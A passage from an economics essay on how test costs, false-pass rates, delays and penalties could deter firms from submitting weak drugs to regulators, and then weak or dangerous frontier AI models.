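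Evidence on what firms do after seeing a trial result is more useful. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) covers 12,621 results from 4,977 Phase II and Phase III trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. In company-sponsored trials, 45.7 per cent of Phase II results were statistically significant, compared with 70.6 per cent in Phase III. In trials sponsored by universities, government agencies and other non-industry bodies, the figures were 34.7 and 34.8 per cent.

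The jump for companies could arise because they take only promising drugs into Phase III, or because they hide or manipulate bad results once the stakes are high. To separate the two explanations, Adda and colleagues read the protocols of the Phase II trials and searched for later Phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They found that companies were more likely to continue when the Phase II results were stronger. They then weighted each Phase II result by the drug's estimated chance of continuing, to estimate what Phase III results would look like if selection were the only difference between the phases.

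| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Phase II and Phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Share of the gap that selection explains | 85% | 29% |
| Unexplained remainder | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

Other definitions of a large company gave broadly similar results, from 57 to 101 per cent for large companies and from 19 to 44 per cent for the others. The method assumes that a drug would do as well in Phase III as in a similar Phase II trial. It could do worse, because lucky results tend not to repeat, or better, because bigger trials detect real effects more easily.

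The study is good evidence that firms, especially large ones, stop testing drugs after disappointing results. It does not show how much of this is due to the regulator's veto, because it has no comparison group of firms that could sell without approval. Even an unregulated firm might refuse to pay for a large trial of a drug that had just done badly.

The results for smaller companies also raise a doubt about the assumption in Carpenter and Ting's model that the regulator sees every test. The number of Phase III results from these companies jumps at the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some results just below it never reached the registry. But a company that leaves a result out of a public registry may still have given it to the FDA, so the gap does not show that the agency was deceived.

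### Small firms that carry on

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) examines why some firms fail to stop developing unpromising drugs. It follows 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies put into human trials between 1990 and 2002. Early-stage firms, which had revenues below $30 million and usually no drug on the market, sponsored 96 of them, and mature firms sponsored the other 139.

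| | Early-stage firms | Mature firms |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 61.4% | 45.3% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| Of drugs quick to reach Phase II, moved to Phase III within three years | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| Of drugs quick to reach Phase II, eventually approved | 8.5% | 28.6% |

Early-stage firms took more drugs forward, and those drugs did worse. Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that managers lose something personally when their only project ends. A firm that maximises its value should start Phase II if

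p₂X − I₂ ≥ A,

where p₂ is the chance of success, X the payoff from success, I₂ the cost of the trial and A what the firm could get for the drug by stopping. A manager who also values keeping the project alive adds a private benefit, b, to the left-hand side. With invented figures of $200 million for X, $20 million for I₂ and $4 million for A, the firm should continue only if the chance of success is at least 12 per cent. If b is worth $10 million to the manager, 7 per cent is enough.

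If this explanation is right, firms with little cash should be less likely to start hopeless trials, because outside investors would refuse to fund them. The study found roughly this pattern. Early-stage firms with large cash reserves took 75.6 per cent of their drugs into Phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs went on to Phase III. Early-stage firms with little cash were only slightly more likely than mature firms to start Phase II.

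Controlling for the drugs' originality and market size barely changed the result, so it does not seem to be because small firms chose riskier projects with more original drugs or larger markets. The few drugs small firms launched also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in first-year sales against $99.7 million for mature firms. An earlier study by Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira attributed large firms' greater success in Phase II to skill in running trials. Skill may well contribute, but it does not easily explain why small firms' readiness to continue depended on how much cash they had.

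Carpenter and Ting use a firm's experience as a stand-in for cheap testing, but this fits poorly with how small firms behaved. In their model, more expensive tests never make a firm more likely to continue with a weak product after a failure, and can make it give up sooner. Yet the firms that carried on after poor results were the small ones, whose trials should cost more. Small and large firms must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in how attached their managers are to a single drug or in how many better projects they have waiting. This suggests that experienced firms with long development may have a lower error rate because they choose their drugs more carefully. In the model, their error rate is lower because the regulator refuses more of their applications.

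### Withdrawal at the European Medicines Agency

Applications that firms withdraw during review are better evidence about the veto itself. By then a company has paid for its trials and has shown, by applying, that it wants to sell the drug. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the number of applications withdrawn during review. In the table, the figures for 2022 come from EMA (2025) and the rest from EMA's *Monthly statistics report* (2026).

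| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive opinion | 89 | 76 | 113 | 102 | 40 |
| Negative opinion | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Withdrawn before an opinion | 11 | 15 | 9 | 14 | 4 |

From 2022 to 2025, firms withdrew 49 applications and EMA gave negative opinions on 22, so more than two-thirds of unsuccessful applications never received an opinion. EMA's *Human Medicines in 2025* (2026) gives different totals for 2025, 22 withdrawals and 7 negative opinions, but withdrawals still outnumber refusals. *Main Reasons for Registration Application Refusal*, citing Pignatti and colleagues, reports that firms withdrew 29 of the 111 applications reviewed between 1997 and 2000, and that only 3 received a negative opinion. Refusals outnumbered withdrawals in the first half of 2026, but there were only ten cases in total, so this may be chance.

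Companies mostly withdraw drug applications because of the regulator's assessment. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* (Hitsch and Seifert, 2026) examines all 330 withdrawn applications that the agency published between 2006 and 2024. In their withdrawal letters, companies gave the agency's evaluation as the reason in 71.8 per cent of cases and marketing strategy in 14.9 per cent. These are the companies' own public explanations, but they are consistent with the agency's documents, which show that its committee had declined to recommend approval in 87.3 per cent of cases. The figures cover generics, biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) and requests to extend existing approvals, as well as new drugs.

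Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, looked more narrowly at new medicines with full applications and counted 31 withdrawals and 16 refusals between 2021 and 2025. The agency sends a first list of questions after 120 days of assessment and a second after 180. Only one firm, which had just been through a takeover and gave commercial reasons, withdrew before receiving the first list. Nine withdrew after the first list without replying, and one withdrew after replying. The other 20 withdrew after day 180, half of them without answering the second list.

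So the veto does lead firms to withdraw, but not quite as Carpenter and Ting's model describes. In the model, the firm withdraws before submitting, so the regulator can infer something about the products that remain. At the EMA, most firms withdraw only after hearing the regulator's objections, so the regulator learns little from the withdrawal.

The withdrawn medicines were not all weak, either. Pennings and colleagues, who work as regulatory consultants, found that the agency had major objections to the clinical evidence in 28 of the 31 cases, most often to the design of the trials. A badly designed trial can leave a good drug without adequate evidence. In eight cases the agency objected to the wording of the drug's proposed use, and a company may prefer to withdraw if a narrower use would earn too little. They also suggest that firms withdraw to avoid the bad publicity and fuller published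 report that come with a refusal. They had no direct evidence of these motives, but if they are right, a refusal harms a firm more than it does in the model.

### Predictions still without a test

Carpenter and Ting did not test their predictions about Type II errors, or wrongful refusals. One prediction is that less experienced firms should suffer more of these errors when development is short. Almost every drug that succeeds abroad eventually wins approval in the United States, which leaves too few outright refusals to study. Delay would be a better measure, but the harm it does is hard to establish. The best-known estimate, by the physician William Wardell, is that the late arrival of one heart drug, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting note that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method, and they know of no attempt to replicate his figure.

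The prediction that firms stop testing their better products sooner after a good result is untested as well. Researchers would need to know what a firm privately believed about its drug, which trial registries do not record. Drug companies also rarely have the option to stop early, as firms in the model do, because the FDA normally expects Phase III trials however good the earlier results were. Accelerated approval is closer to the model because it sometimes lets a firm apply after Phase II. A study could compare firms that applied then with eligible firms that ran another trial first, and see whose drugs did better in later use.

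## How strict and costly a test must be to deter weak products

Carpenter and Ting assumed test costs too low to deter a firm on their own. But the late-stage trials on which drug approval depends cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a firm that expects its drug to fail may decide not to start one. Its decision depends on how the trial's cost compares with the value of approval, and on how likely a weak drug is to pass by chance.

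### The C/R rule

Suppose a firm knows that its product is weak. Testing costs C, which the firm cannot recover. The product passes anyway with probability α, the false-pass rate, and the firm then earns R. On average the firm makes αR − C, so it has no reason to test if

αR ≤ C, or equivalently α ≤ C/R.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million, an ineffective drug passes 5 per cent of the time and an effective one passes 80 per cent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a firm that tests an ineffective drug can expect to lose $5 million (0.05 × 100 − 10), so only firms with effective drugs run trials and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, testing an ineffective drug earns $40 million on average, so firms do it. If they tested 2,000 ineffective drugs and 100 effective ones,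 100 ineffective and 80 effective drugs would be approved, so 56 per cent of approved drugs would not work.

The trial is equally accurate in both cases. To deter weak drugs when approval is worth $1 billion, the regulator would have to cut the false-pass rate to 1 per cent or require a trial that costs at least $50 million.

Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, points out that a firm cannot get round the rule by repeating the trial. In the $100 million case, an ineffective drug would need 20 trials on average to pass, so the firm would spend $200 million to earn $100 million. Testing several claims in one trial can require a stricter standard for each claim, because the claims share the cost. If the $10 million trial covered five uses of the drug, each worth $100 million, an ineffective drug would bring in $25 million on average. The false-pass rate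 for each use would have to fall to 2 per cent to remove the expected profit. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus generalise this result in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. The standard for each claim should tighten to the extent that research costs stay fixed as claims are added. If costs rise in proportion to the number of claims, no adjustment is necessary.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derived the C/R rule while trying to explain why regulators and scientists limit false positives to conventional levels such as 5 per cent. One standard justification is that a false positive is 19 times as bad as a false negative, which seems a lot. A regulator that cared equally about both errors would approve any product that beat the alternative in its trial, however narrowly. That might be sensible if products arrived at random, but firms choose what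 to submit. Tetenov notes that anyone could think up thousands of useless school reforms, and that people would test them if doing so were profitable.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, estimates that the rule would allow a false-pass rate of about 15 per cent for an average Phase III drug trial, by dividing an average trial cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of $802 million. The profit figure is the average research spending per approved drug, which Tetenov uses because an earlier study found that the two were roughly equal. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, so their limit is 2.7 per cent. On these figures, a single test at the 5 per cent level would deter a firm from testing a weak drug if it expected average profits, but not if it expected the profits of a bestseller.

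### When the regulator does not know how many products are weak

In Carpenter and Ting's model, some firms with weak products always take part. The C/R rule keeps all of them out if the regulator announces the standard in advance and keeps to it, but the rule can be stricter than necessary. If a trial again costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the rule sets the false-pass rate at 1 per cent. Tightening the rate from 5 to 1 per cent cuts an effective drug's chance of passing from 80 to 56 per cent, assuming the trial stays the same size and its results follow a normal distribution. The table shows the net benefit for every 100 effective drugs, assuming that approving an ineffective drug does as much harm (−1) as approving an effective one does good (+1).

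| Ineffective drugs per effective drug | 5% false-pass rate | 1% false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 56 |
| 5 | 55 | 56 |
| 20 | −20 | 56 |
| 100 | −420 | 56 |

The looser test does better when there are few ineffective drugs, but it does far more harm than good when there are many. The stricter test has the same result in both cases because firms never submit ineffective drugs under it.

Bates and colleagues prove a general version of this. A regulator that knows nothing about the mix of good and weak products, and wants the best worst-case payoff, must make every weak product unprofitable. Only good products then enter, so the regulator's payoff cannot be negative. If any weak product could make money, a large enough number of them would bring the payoff below zero.

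Tetenov shows that the C/R test is better than refusing every product, because both avoid a loss but the test lets some good products through. He also finds that a regulator with a definite belief about the mix of good and weak products should always be somewhat more lenient than the C/R test, but should move closer to it the more weak products it expects. The regulator would have trouble forming that belief from experience where a strict test is already in force, because the firms it deters never apply and so can't be counted.

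### Evidence as a bet

Approval is usually all or nothing, but a regulator could let a firm earn more when its evidence is stronger. Bates and colleagues consider a licence that caps the firm's profit according to the trial result. Weak products stay out if their licences are worth no more on average than C, the cost of the trial. Dividing the licence's value by C gives what statisticians call an e-value.

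Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the product is weak. An e-value is like the payout on a $1 bet that the product is good. If the product is weak, the bet makes no money on average, so a payout of $20 would be surprising, and a larger payout is stronger evidence that the product is good. The more familiar p-value is the probability that a weak product would do at least as well as this one did, so a smaller p-value is stronger evidence.

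Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 million trial has three possible results:

| Result | Chance if weak | Chance if good | E-value | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4% | 60% | 15 | $150 million |
| Mixed | 16% | 30% | 1.875 | $18.75 million |
| Poor | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | $1.25 million |

The e-value here is the chance of the test result if the product is good, divided by the chance of the same result if it is weak. A weak product's licence is worth $10 million on average (0.04 × 150 + 0.16 × 18.75 + 0.8 × 1.25), which equals the cost of the test, so its firm gains nothing by testing. A good product's licence is worth about $96 million on average.

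If the market is large enough, a firm with a good product would prefer a different licence, worth $250 million after a strong result and nothing otherwise. This licence also averages $10 million for a weak product, but it averages $150 million for a good one. Bates and colleagues show that a firm maximising its expected profit will choose a licence of this kind from all those that deter weak products. The firm earns the full R if the result clears a threshold where the false-pass rate is exactly C/R, which is the same as ordinary approval under the C/R rule.

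A regulator that offered a menu of such licences would need to know only the trial's cost, because a firm with a larger market would choose a stricter test for itself. But the FDA does not cap profits, and a regulator that can only approve or refuse also has to estimate R.

### What a placebo would be worth at the FDA

Bates and colleagues use the same reasoning to ask whether a company could profit by putting a placebo through the FDA's approval process. They compare three simplified rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. The standard rule requires success in two trials, and a placebo has a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding in each. The second rule requires success in one trial with a stricter threshold. The loosest requires success in only one of two trials. The FDA rarely approves a drug on such a record, but it did so for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The last column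 of the table is the cost of the trials, C, divided by a placebo's chance of approval, α.

| Rule | Chance a placebo passes | Expected value if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | Approval profit at which a placebo breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m | $80 billion |
| One strict trial | 0.5% | −$45m | About 0 | +$450m | $10 billion |
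| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn | $1 billion |

The two-trial rule deters firms from seeking approval for placebos for all but the most profitable drugs, while the loosest rule barely deters them even when the drug would earn an ordinary profit. This suggests that if a frontier AI model were cheap to test and very profitable to release, deterring developers from submitting weak models would take a test that such models almost never passed.

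The $50 million figure is low. Other estimates that Bates and colleagues cite put the average cost of Phase III at $255 million or more, but they argue that a company with a drug unlikely to work would choose small, cheap trials. At $255 million, a company putting a placebo through one strict trial for a $10 billion prize would lose $205 million on average instead of breaking even. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage and insurers' reluctance to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence, all of which make seeking approval for a weak drug less attractive.

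The problem can arise even if no company tests an actual placebo, because drug companies have a huge stock of abandoned candidates and a loose standard could make many of them worth trying again. Companies are rarely sure that these drugs are useless. Tetenov shows that the C/R rule can still deter uncertain firms from making bad bets, but only under certain conditions. One is that profits do not rise at an increasing rate with quality.

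In Tetenov's counterexample, scaled up to dollars, a firm thinks its product has a 90 per cent chance of being harmful and earning nothing, and a 10 per cent chance of being excellent and earning $1 billion. A product with no effect would earn $100 million and the test costs $50 million, so the rule allows a false-pass rate of 50 per cent. At that standard, an excellent product passes 84 per cent of the time and a harmful one 16 per cent. The firm can expect to make $34 million after paying for the test, so it goes ahead. Overall, the regulator has a 14 per cent chance of approving a harmful product and an 8 per cent chance of approving an excellent one. The rule fails here because a small chance of a large profit makes the test worthwhile for the firm, while others bear most of the harm if the product is bad.

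The FDA recently announced that it would normally require one adequate trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). By Prasad and Makary's figures, this raises an inert drug's chance of passing by luck from 6 to 250 in 10,000. If the trial cost $50 million, testing an inert drug would break even if approval brought $2 billion in profit, compared with $80 billion under the two-trial rule. Prasad and Makary say that a pivotal trial may cost between $30 million and $150 million, which would put the break-even profit under the new rule between $1.2 billion and $6 billion.

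Confirmatory evidence, such as research on how the drug works or results from similar drugs, should make bluffing harder than these figures imply. If only one placebo in five could produce such evidence, the false-pass rate would fall back to 0.5 per cent and, with a $50 million trial, the break-even point would rise to $10 billion. Prasad and Makary also argue that two trials are most useful when developers test inert substances, which they think is less of a concern with modern drug discovery. However, developers choose what to test partly based on the standard they face. Prasad and Makary expect a surge in drug development, and their argument assumes the additional drugs will be about as promising as current ones.

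The change may have less practical effect than it appears to, because Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the most common number of studies behind a new approval has been one since 2017.

### When strict rules keep good products out

Suppose a good drug for a rare disease would earn $75 million if approved, and its trial costs $50 million. If the drug has an 80 per cent chance of passing, the firm can expect to earn $60 million, so it runs the trial. If a stricter standard cuts that chance to 56 per cent, the firm can expect only $42 million and doesn't run it. Patients lose a good drug, and the stricter standard has no benefit here, because a weak drug with such a small market would not have been worth testing even under the original standard.

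*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies this trade-off in a model where the firm knows how effective its drug is and chooses how many patients to enrol. A larger trial helps show that a good drug is better than existing treatments, but it also makes a weak drug's failings clearer. A firm with a weak drug would therefore run the smallest trial the regulator accepts.

A drug exactly as good as existing treatments passes with probability α whatever the size of the trial, so its firm would also choose the smallest one. Hossain and colleagues define the critical threshold, α̂, as the standard at which this firm breaks even. In their model it works out as

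α̂ = (c₀ + c × n_min)/R,

where c₀ is the fixed cost, c the cost per patient and n_min the smallest number of patients allowed. This is the C/R rule again, with C equal to the cost of the cheapest acceptable trial. Raising the minimum trial size makes the test more expensive for a weak drug, so the regulator can afford a more lenient threshold.

A standard of α̂ already keeps out all weak drugs, so a stricter one prevents no more Type I errors. But it causes more Type II errors, because more good drugs fail and more firms with good drugs never apply. The best standard is therefore never stricter than α̂. Loosening the standard past α̂ increases Type I errors and further reduces Type II errors. A regulator that worries far more about Type I errors should stay close to α̂, while one that worries more about losing good drugs may want a looser standard.

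Refusals alone can mislead a regulator about whether a looser standard is helping. In some of Hossain and colleagues' simulations, loosening a very strict standard raises the failure rate among the good drugs that firms submit, because firms start submitting drugs that are only slightly better than existing ones, and these often fail. The total number of good drugs lost still falls, because firms previously did not submit those drugs at all.

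Hossain and colleagues then estimated α̂ for three categories of drugs, using public data on costs and revenues. As a rough check on their results, the last column shows the median fixed cost divided by 0.05, which ignores the cost of patients.

| | Revenue if approved | Median fixed cost | Cost per patient | Revenue at which fixed cost alone gives α̂ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | $1.5–50 billion | $648 million | About $130,000 | $13 billion |
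| Cardiovascular drugs | $1–10 billion | $141 million | About $130,000 | $3 billion |
| Vaccines | $6.9–36.9 billion | $886 million | $50,000 | $18 billion |

They conclude that the conventional 5 per cent threshold is about right for a drug with typical revenue in each category. For a cancer drug that would earn $5 billion, α̂ is between 10 and 20 per cent, so on their figures a 5 per cent threshold is too strict.

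This comparison uses rough averages and does not show that companies behave as the model predicts. The fixed costs include research that a company has already paid for when it decides whether to run the final trial, so that spending cannot deter it. Excluding this research would lower α̂. The calculation also treats revenue as profit, and correcting this would raise α̂. The FDA has traditionally required two successful trials, a much stricter standard than a single test at 5 per cent, so by this model its traditional rule was too strict for typical drugs.

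A regulator could in principle set a different threshold for each drug. Tetenov notes that a regulator tied to a conventional threshold can instead change the costs and profits, as the US Orphan Drug Act tried to do for rare diseases by making trials effectively cheaper and approval more valuable. Both changes make testing more attractive for weak drugs as well as good ones. But C/R starts out high in a small market, so the regulator can usually encourage good drugs without making weak ones profitable.

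### When evidence arrives over time

These calculations assume that the firm pays the full cost before it sees any results, but a firm that can stop early risks less. Under the two-trial rule, a company that committed $50 million to two trials at once would need an approval profit of $80 billion to break even on a placebo. If it ran one $25 million trial first and paid for the second only if the first succeeded, $41 billion would be enough.

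Checking the results as they come in also gives a weak product more chances to pass by luck. If a firm could look at its p-value after every patient and apply for approval as soon as it fell below 5 per cent, the false-pass rate would be well above 5 per cent.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design rules that still deter weak products when the firm can stop testing whenever it likes. The rules use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for a weak product, whatever stopping rule the firm uses.

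Suppose the existing treatment cures half of all patients and a firm hopes its new one cures 70 per cent. The evidence starts at 1. Each cure multiplies it by 1.4 (0.7/0.5) and each failure by 0.6 (0.3/0.5). If the new treatment also cures only half of patients, the average multiplier is 1, so the firm cannot raise its expected evidence by choosing when to stop the trial. If the treatment does cure 70 per cent, the evidence typically grows by almost 9 per cent with each patient and reaches 20 after about 36 patients.

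This limits how often a weak product can produce strong evidence by chance. Suppose a firm with a weak product stops testing as soon as its evidence reaches some level a. Its average evidence when it stops cannot exceed 1, so the probability of ever reaching a is at most 1/a, a result known as Ville's inequality. A weak product has at most a 1 in 4 chance of ever reaching 4 and a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

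The regulator can then reward the firm in stages, with a payment r_j the first time the evidence reaches a milestone a_j. The payment could be permission to sell to some patients, worth r_j in profit. A weak product can expect to earn at most r_j/a_j from each milestone, so the scheme deters it if

r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C.

For example, suppose entry costs $10 million. When the evidence reaches 4, the regulator lets the firm treat a small group of patients, which is worth $16 million. When it reaches 20, the regulator opens the rest of the market, worth another $120 million. A firm with a weak product can expect to earn at most 16/4 + 120/20 = $10 million, which only covers the entry cost. A firm with a good product that reaches both milestones earns $136 million.

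Early access uses up this allowance quickly. If the small group were worth $32 million, the first milestone would use $8 million of the $10 million, and the rest of the market could be worth no more than $40 million. Chugg and colleagues simulate two schemes with milestones at 2, 4 and 8. A firm that reaches all three earns 2.8 times C if 80 per cent of the allowance goes to the first milestone and 7 times C if 80 per cent goes to the last, though in the second case it waits longer for most of the money.

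The scheme depends on the firm paying all of C at the start. In a real trial, much of the cost comes with each new patient, so a firm with a weak product might spend $2 million trying to reach the first milestone and give up if it failed. In the example, its expected reward could be as much as $4 million, which would make the gamble worthwhile. Bates and colleagues' version for multi-stage trials deals with this by tying the licence to what the firm spends at each stage, but the regulator has to fix the number of stages in advance.

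## Whether testing costs would deter frontier AI developers

Expensive trials can deter firms from submitting weak drugs to the regulator because most drugs earn only a few times what their trials cost. The gap between revenue and testing costs is much wider for frontier AI. Nobody has published a full account of the cost of testing a model, but partial figures allow a rough estimate.

### What a developer spends on testing

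Ben Cottier estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and in time would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Auditing the whole company would presumably add to that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of assurance. At the higher levels, auditors would examine more of a company's systems in more detail and try to rule out deception.

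The developer also runs its own tests. OpenAI reports that before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. At an assumed $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost about $1 million.

Outside evaluators have so far needed little staff time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which evaluators worked inside an AI company. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems, and a team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, which would cost both sides more.

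Adequate tests are also getting more expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger in cybersecurity tests, so a test with a smaller budget may underestimate them. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a cost of $46,000 for 242 benchmark runs by AI agents, and fifty times that would be $2.3 million. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), information about a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so buying information about fifty flaws for a test would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

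The largest missing cost is the developer's own staff. If fifty people worked on one model's tests for a year and each cost $500,000, they would add $25 million. A reasonable range for C is therefore $5 million to $50 million. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, and $50 million is about half a per cent of that.

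Even this may overstate the deterrent. Testing costs can discourage a developer from applying only if it could avoid them by not applying, and OpenAI ran its jailbreak search even though no regulator held a veto. When a government agency pays for the tests, they cost the developer almost nothing. Companies have supplied METR with access and tokens, which uses some of their computing power, but they have not paid the evaluators' salaries. The cost of training does not discourage applying either, because the developer has already spent that money.

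### The false-pass rate that deterrence would need

Approval profit is harder to estimate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating margin of 15 per cent, excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges. On those figures, operating profit is about $2.6 billion a quarter, or $10 billion a year.

One model could be worth much less than $10 billion to its developer, because customers can keep using the previous one. GPT-6.2 did little to raise OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. But one model could also be worth more than $10 billion, because Anthropic's margin is what remains after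 paying for research on future models, and Anthropic would not get that money back if the regulator refused approval.

Each figure in the table is C divided by R, the highest false-pass rate at which a developer would have no reason to test a model that is too dangerous to approve. The $50 billion column uses a full year of OpenAI's revenue with no costs deducted, so it is an extreme case. The $500 million row is far above any published estimate of testing costs.

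| Test cost | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| $50 million | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 50% | 5% | 1% |

If approval is worth $10 billion, a test that costs $50 million will deter developers from submitting weak models only if it passes at most one in 200 of them. If the test costs $5 million, it can pass at most one in 2,000. For comparison, the FDA's traditional two-trial rule would approve about one placebo in 1,600. A test that passed 5 per cent of weak models would have to cost $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about that much in 2024 on the final training runs of all the models it released.

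These rates are an inference from the C/R rule, not a finding about developers. They assume the developer knows its model is weak, applies only once and cares only about its average profit. A developer unsure whether its model is weak would be harder to deter.

### Why delay is a poor substitute

Review takes time, which is worth far more to a developer than the tests cost. A month of OpenAI's revenue in late 2026 is about $4.2 billion, more than 80 times the highest estimate of C. A month's review might therefore deter developers from submitting weak models even if the tests were cheap.

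But a developer loses sales to delay only if its model passes. If the regulator refuses the model, there were no sales to lose. With D as the loss from delay, a weak model's expected gain is

α(R − D) − C.

Suppose a weak model has a 5 per cent chance of passing, approval is worth $10 billion and testing costs $50 million. Without any delay, its developer can expect to gain $450 million (0.05 × $10 billion − $50 million). If a delay reduces the value of approval by $4.2 billion, the expected gain falls to $240 million, so the developer still applies. The delay deters the developer no more than an extra $210 million in testing costs would.

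A month's revenue is also a high estimate for D, since OpenAI would keep selling its older models during the review and would save the cost of running the new one. The loss could exceed a month's revenue only if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

Delay alone would have to cost the developer $9 billion, or 90 per cent of the approval profit, to make the weak model unprofitable. That cost would fall mostly on the models the regulator wants to approve. A good model that passes 80 per cent of the time would bring in $0.75 billion on average instead of $7.95 billion. Raising the test cost to $500 million would deter the weak model just as well, and the good model would still bring in $7.5 billion on average.

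It also uses up much of a model's useful life. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against approval regulation, notes that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. A three-month review would take between a fifth and a third of that. The review might still be worthwhile if the regulator learned enough from it, but it would then be justified by better evidence, not deterrence. The developer pays for waiting staff and idle chips whatever the result, so these costs, unlike lost sales, belong in C.

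### A penalty for failing

A penalty works the other way round from delay, because it falls only on developers whose models fail. If a failed application costs the developer F, a weak model is not worth submitting when

αR − C − (1 − α)F ≤ 0.

With a false-pass rate of 5 per cent, approval worth $10 billion and a test cost of $50 million, F must be at least $474 million ($450 million divided by 0.95). The next table shows how this changes with the accuracy of the test. The last column gives the average penalty for a good model, assuming it fails 20 per cent of the time.

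| False-pass rate | Penalty needed | Average cost to a good model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $51 million | $10 million |
| 5% | $474 million | $95 million |
| 20% | $2.4 billion | $490 million |
| 50% | $9.9 billion | $2.0 billion |

So a penalty can make up for a cheap test, and even for a fairly inaccurate one, but the amounts soon become very large.

The leading developers could afford the testing costs. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and $474 million is about 0.3 per cent of that. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that rich technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a company that cannot enter the market earns nothing there. That is a good objection to small fines, but a penalty can deter a company from submitting a weak model if it exceeds what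 the company could expect to gain by trying, even if it does not hurt the company as a whole.

An application fee that the developer pays whatever the result is part of C, not a penalty in this sense. Such a fee would have to be $450 million to deter the weak model's developer in the example, and a good model's developer would have to pay it in full too. A deposit of $474 million, refunded on approval, would cost the good model's developer only $95 million on average.

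Who receives a forfeited deposit affects the regulator's incentives. The AI Now Institute points out that the FDA relies on company fees and has to submit its budgets to the companies that pay them, which gives the industry leverage. An AI regulator that kept forfeited deposits would have the opposite problem, because it would gain by refusing approval. Sending the money to the treasury would avoid this.

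With a bond, the developer guarantees the penalty before testing starts, so the money is available if the developer fails. This matters most for small companies. Tying up $474 million for three months at an annual cost of 10 per cent would add about $12 million to the cost of applying.

Published refusals might cost a developer more than any fine. Investors react strongly to bad news about AI companies. Shares in CoreWeave, which supplies computing power for AI, fell 12 per cent on the day the report of OpenAI's stalled revenue came out, though trouble at Nvidia contributed. But nobody can set the size of this penalty in advance, and refusing a model as dangerous could even advertise how capable it is. Developers could also avoid a published refusal by withdrawing models late in the review, as drug companies do at the European Medicines Agency. Publication, like any other penalty, would therefore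 have to cover models that developers withdraw after testing has begun, perhaps with a smaller penalty for early withdrawal.

Limits on resubmission make delay a penalty. If a repaired model would earn $10 billion over a year, barring it for about 17 days after a refusal would cost the developer $474 million. When 95 per cent of weak models fail, a loss that follows a refusal deters 19 times as much as an equal loss that precedes an approval. Without a limit, the developer could keep resubmitting until it won approval, at an average cost of $1 billion for a prize of $10 billion.

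### When the dangerous model earns more

So far I have assumed that both kinds of AI model are worth the same once approved. In Carpenter and Ting's model the better product earns more, which makes the regulator's job easier. In frontier AI the more dangerous product could earn more, because the abilities customers pay for can also make it dangerous to everybody else.

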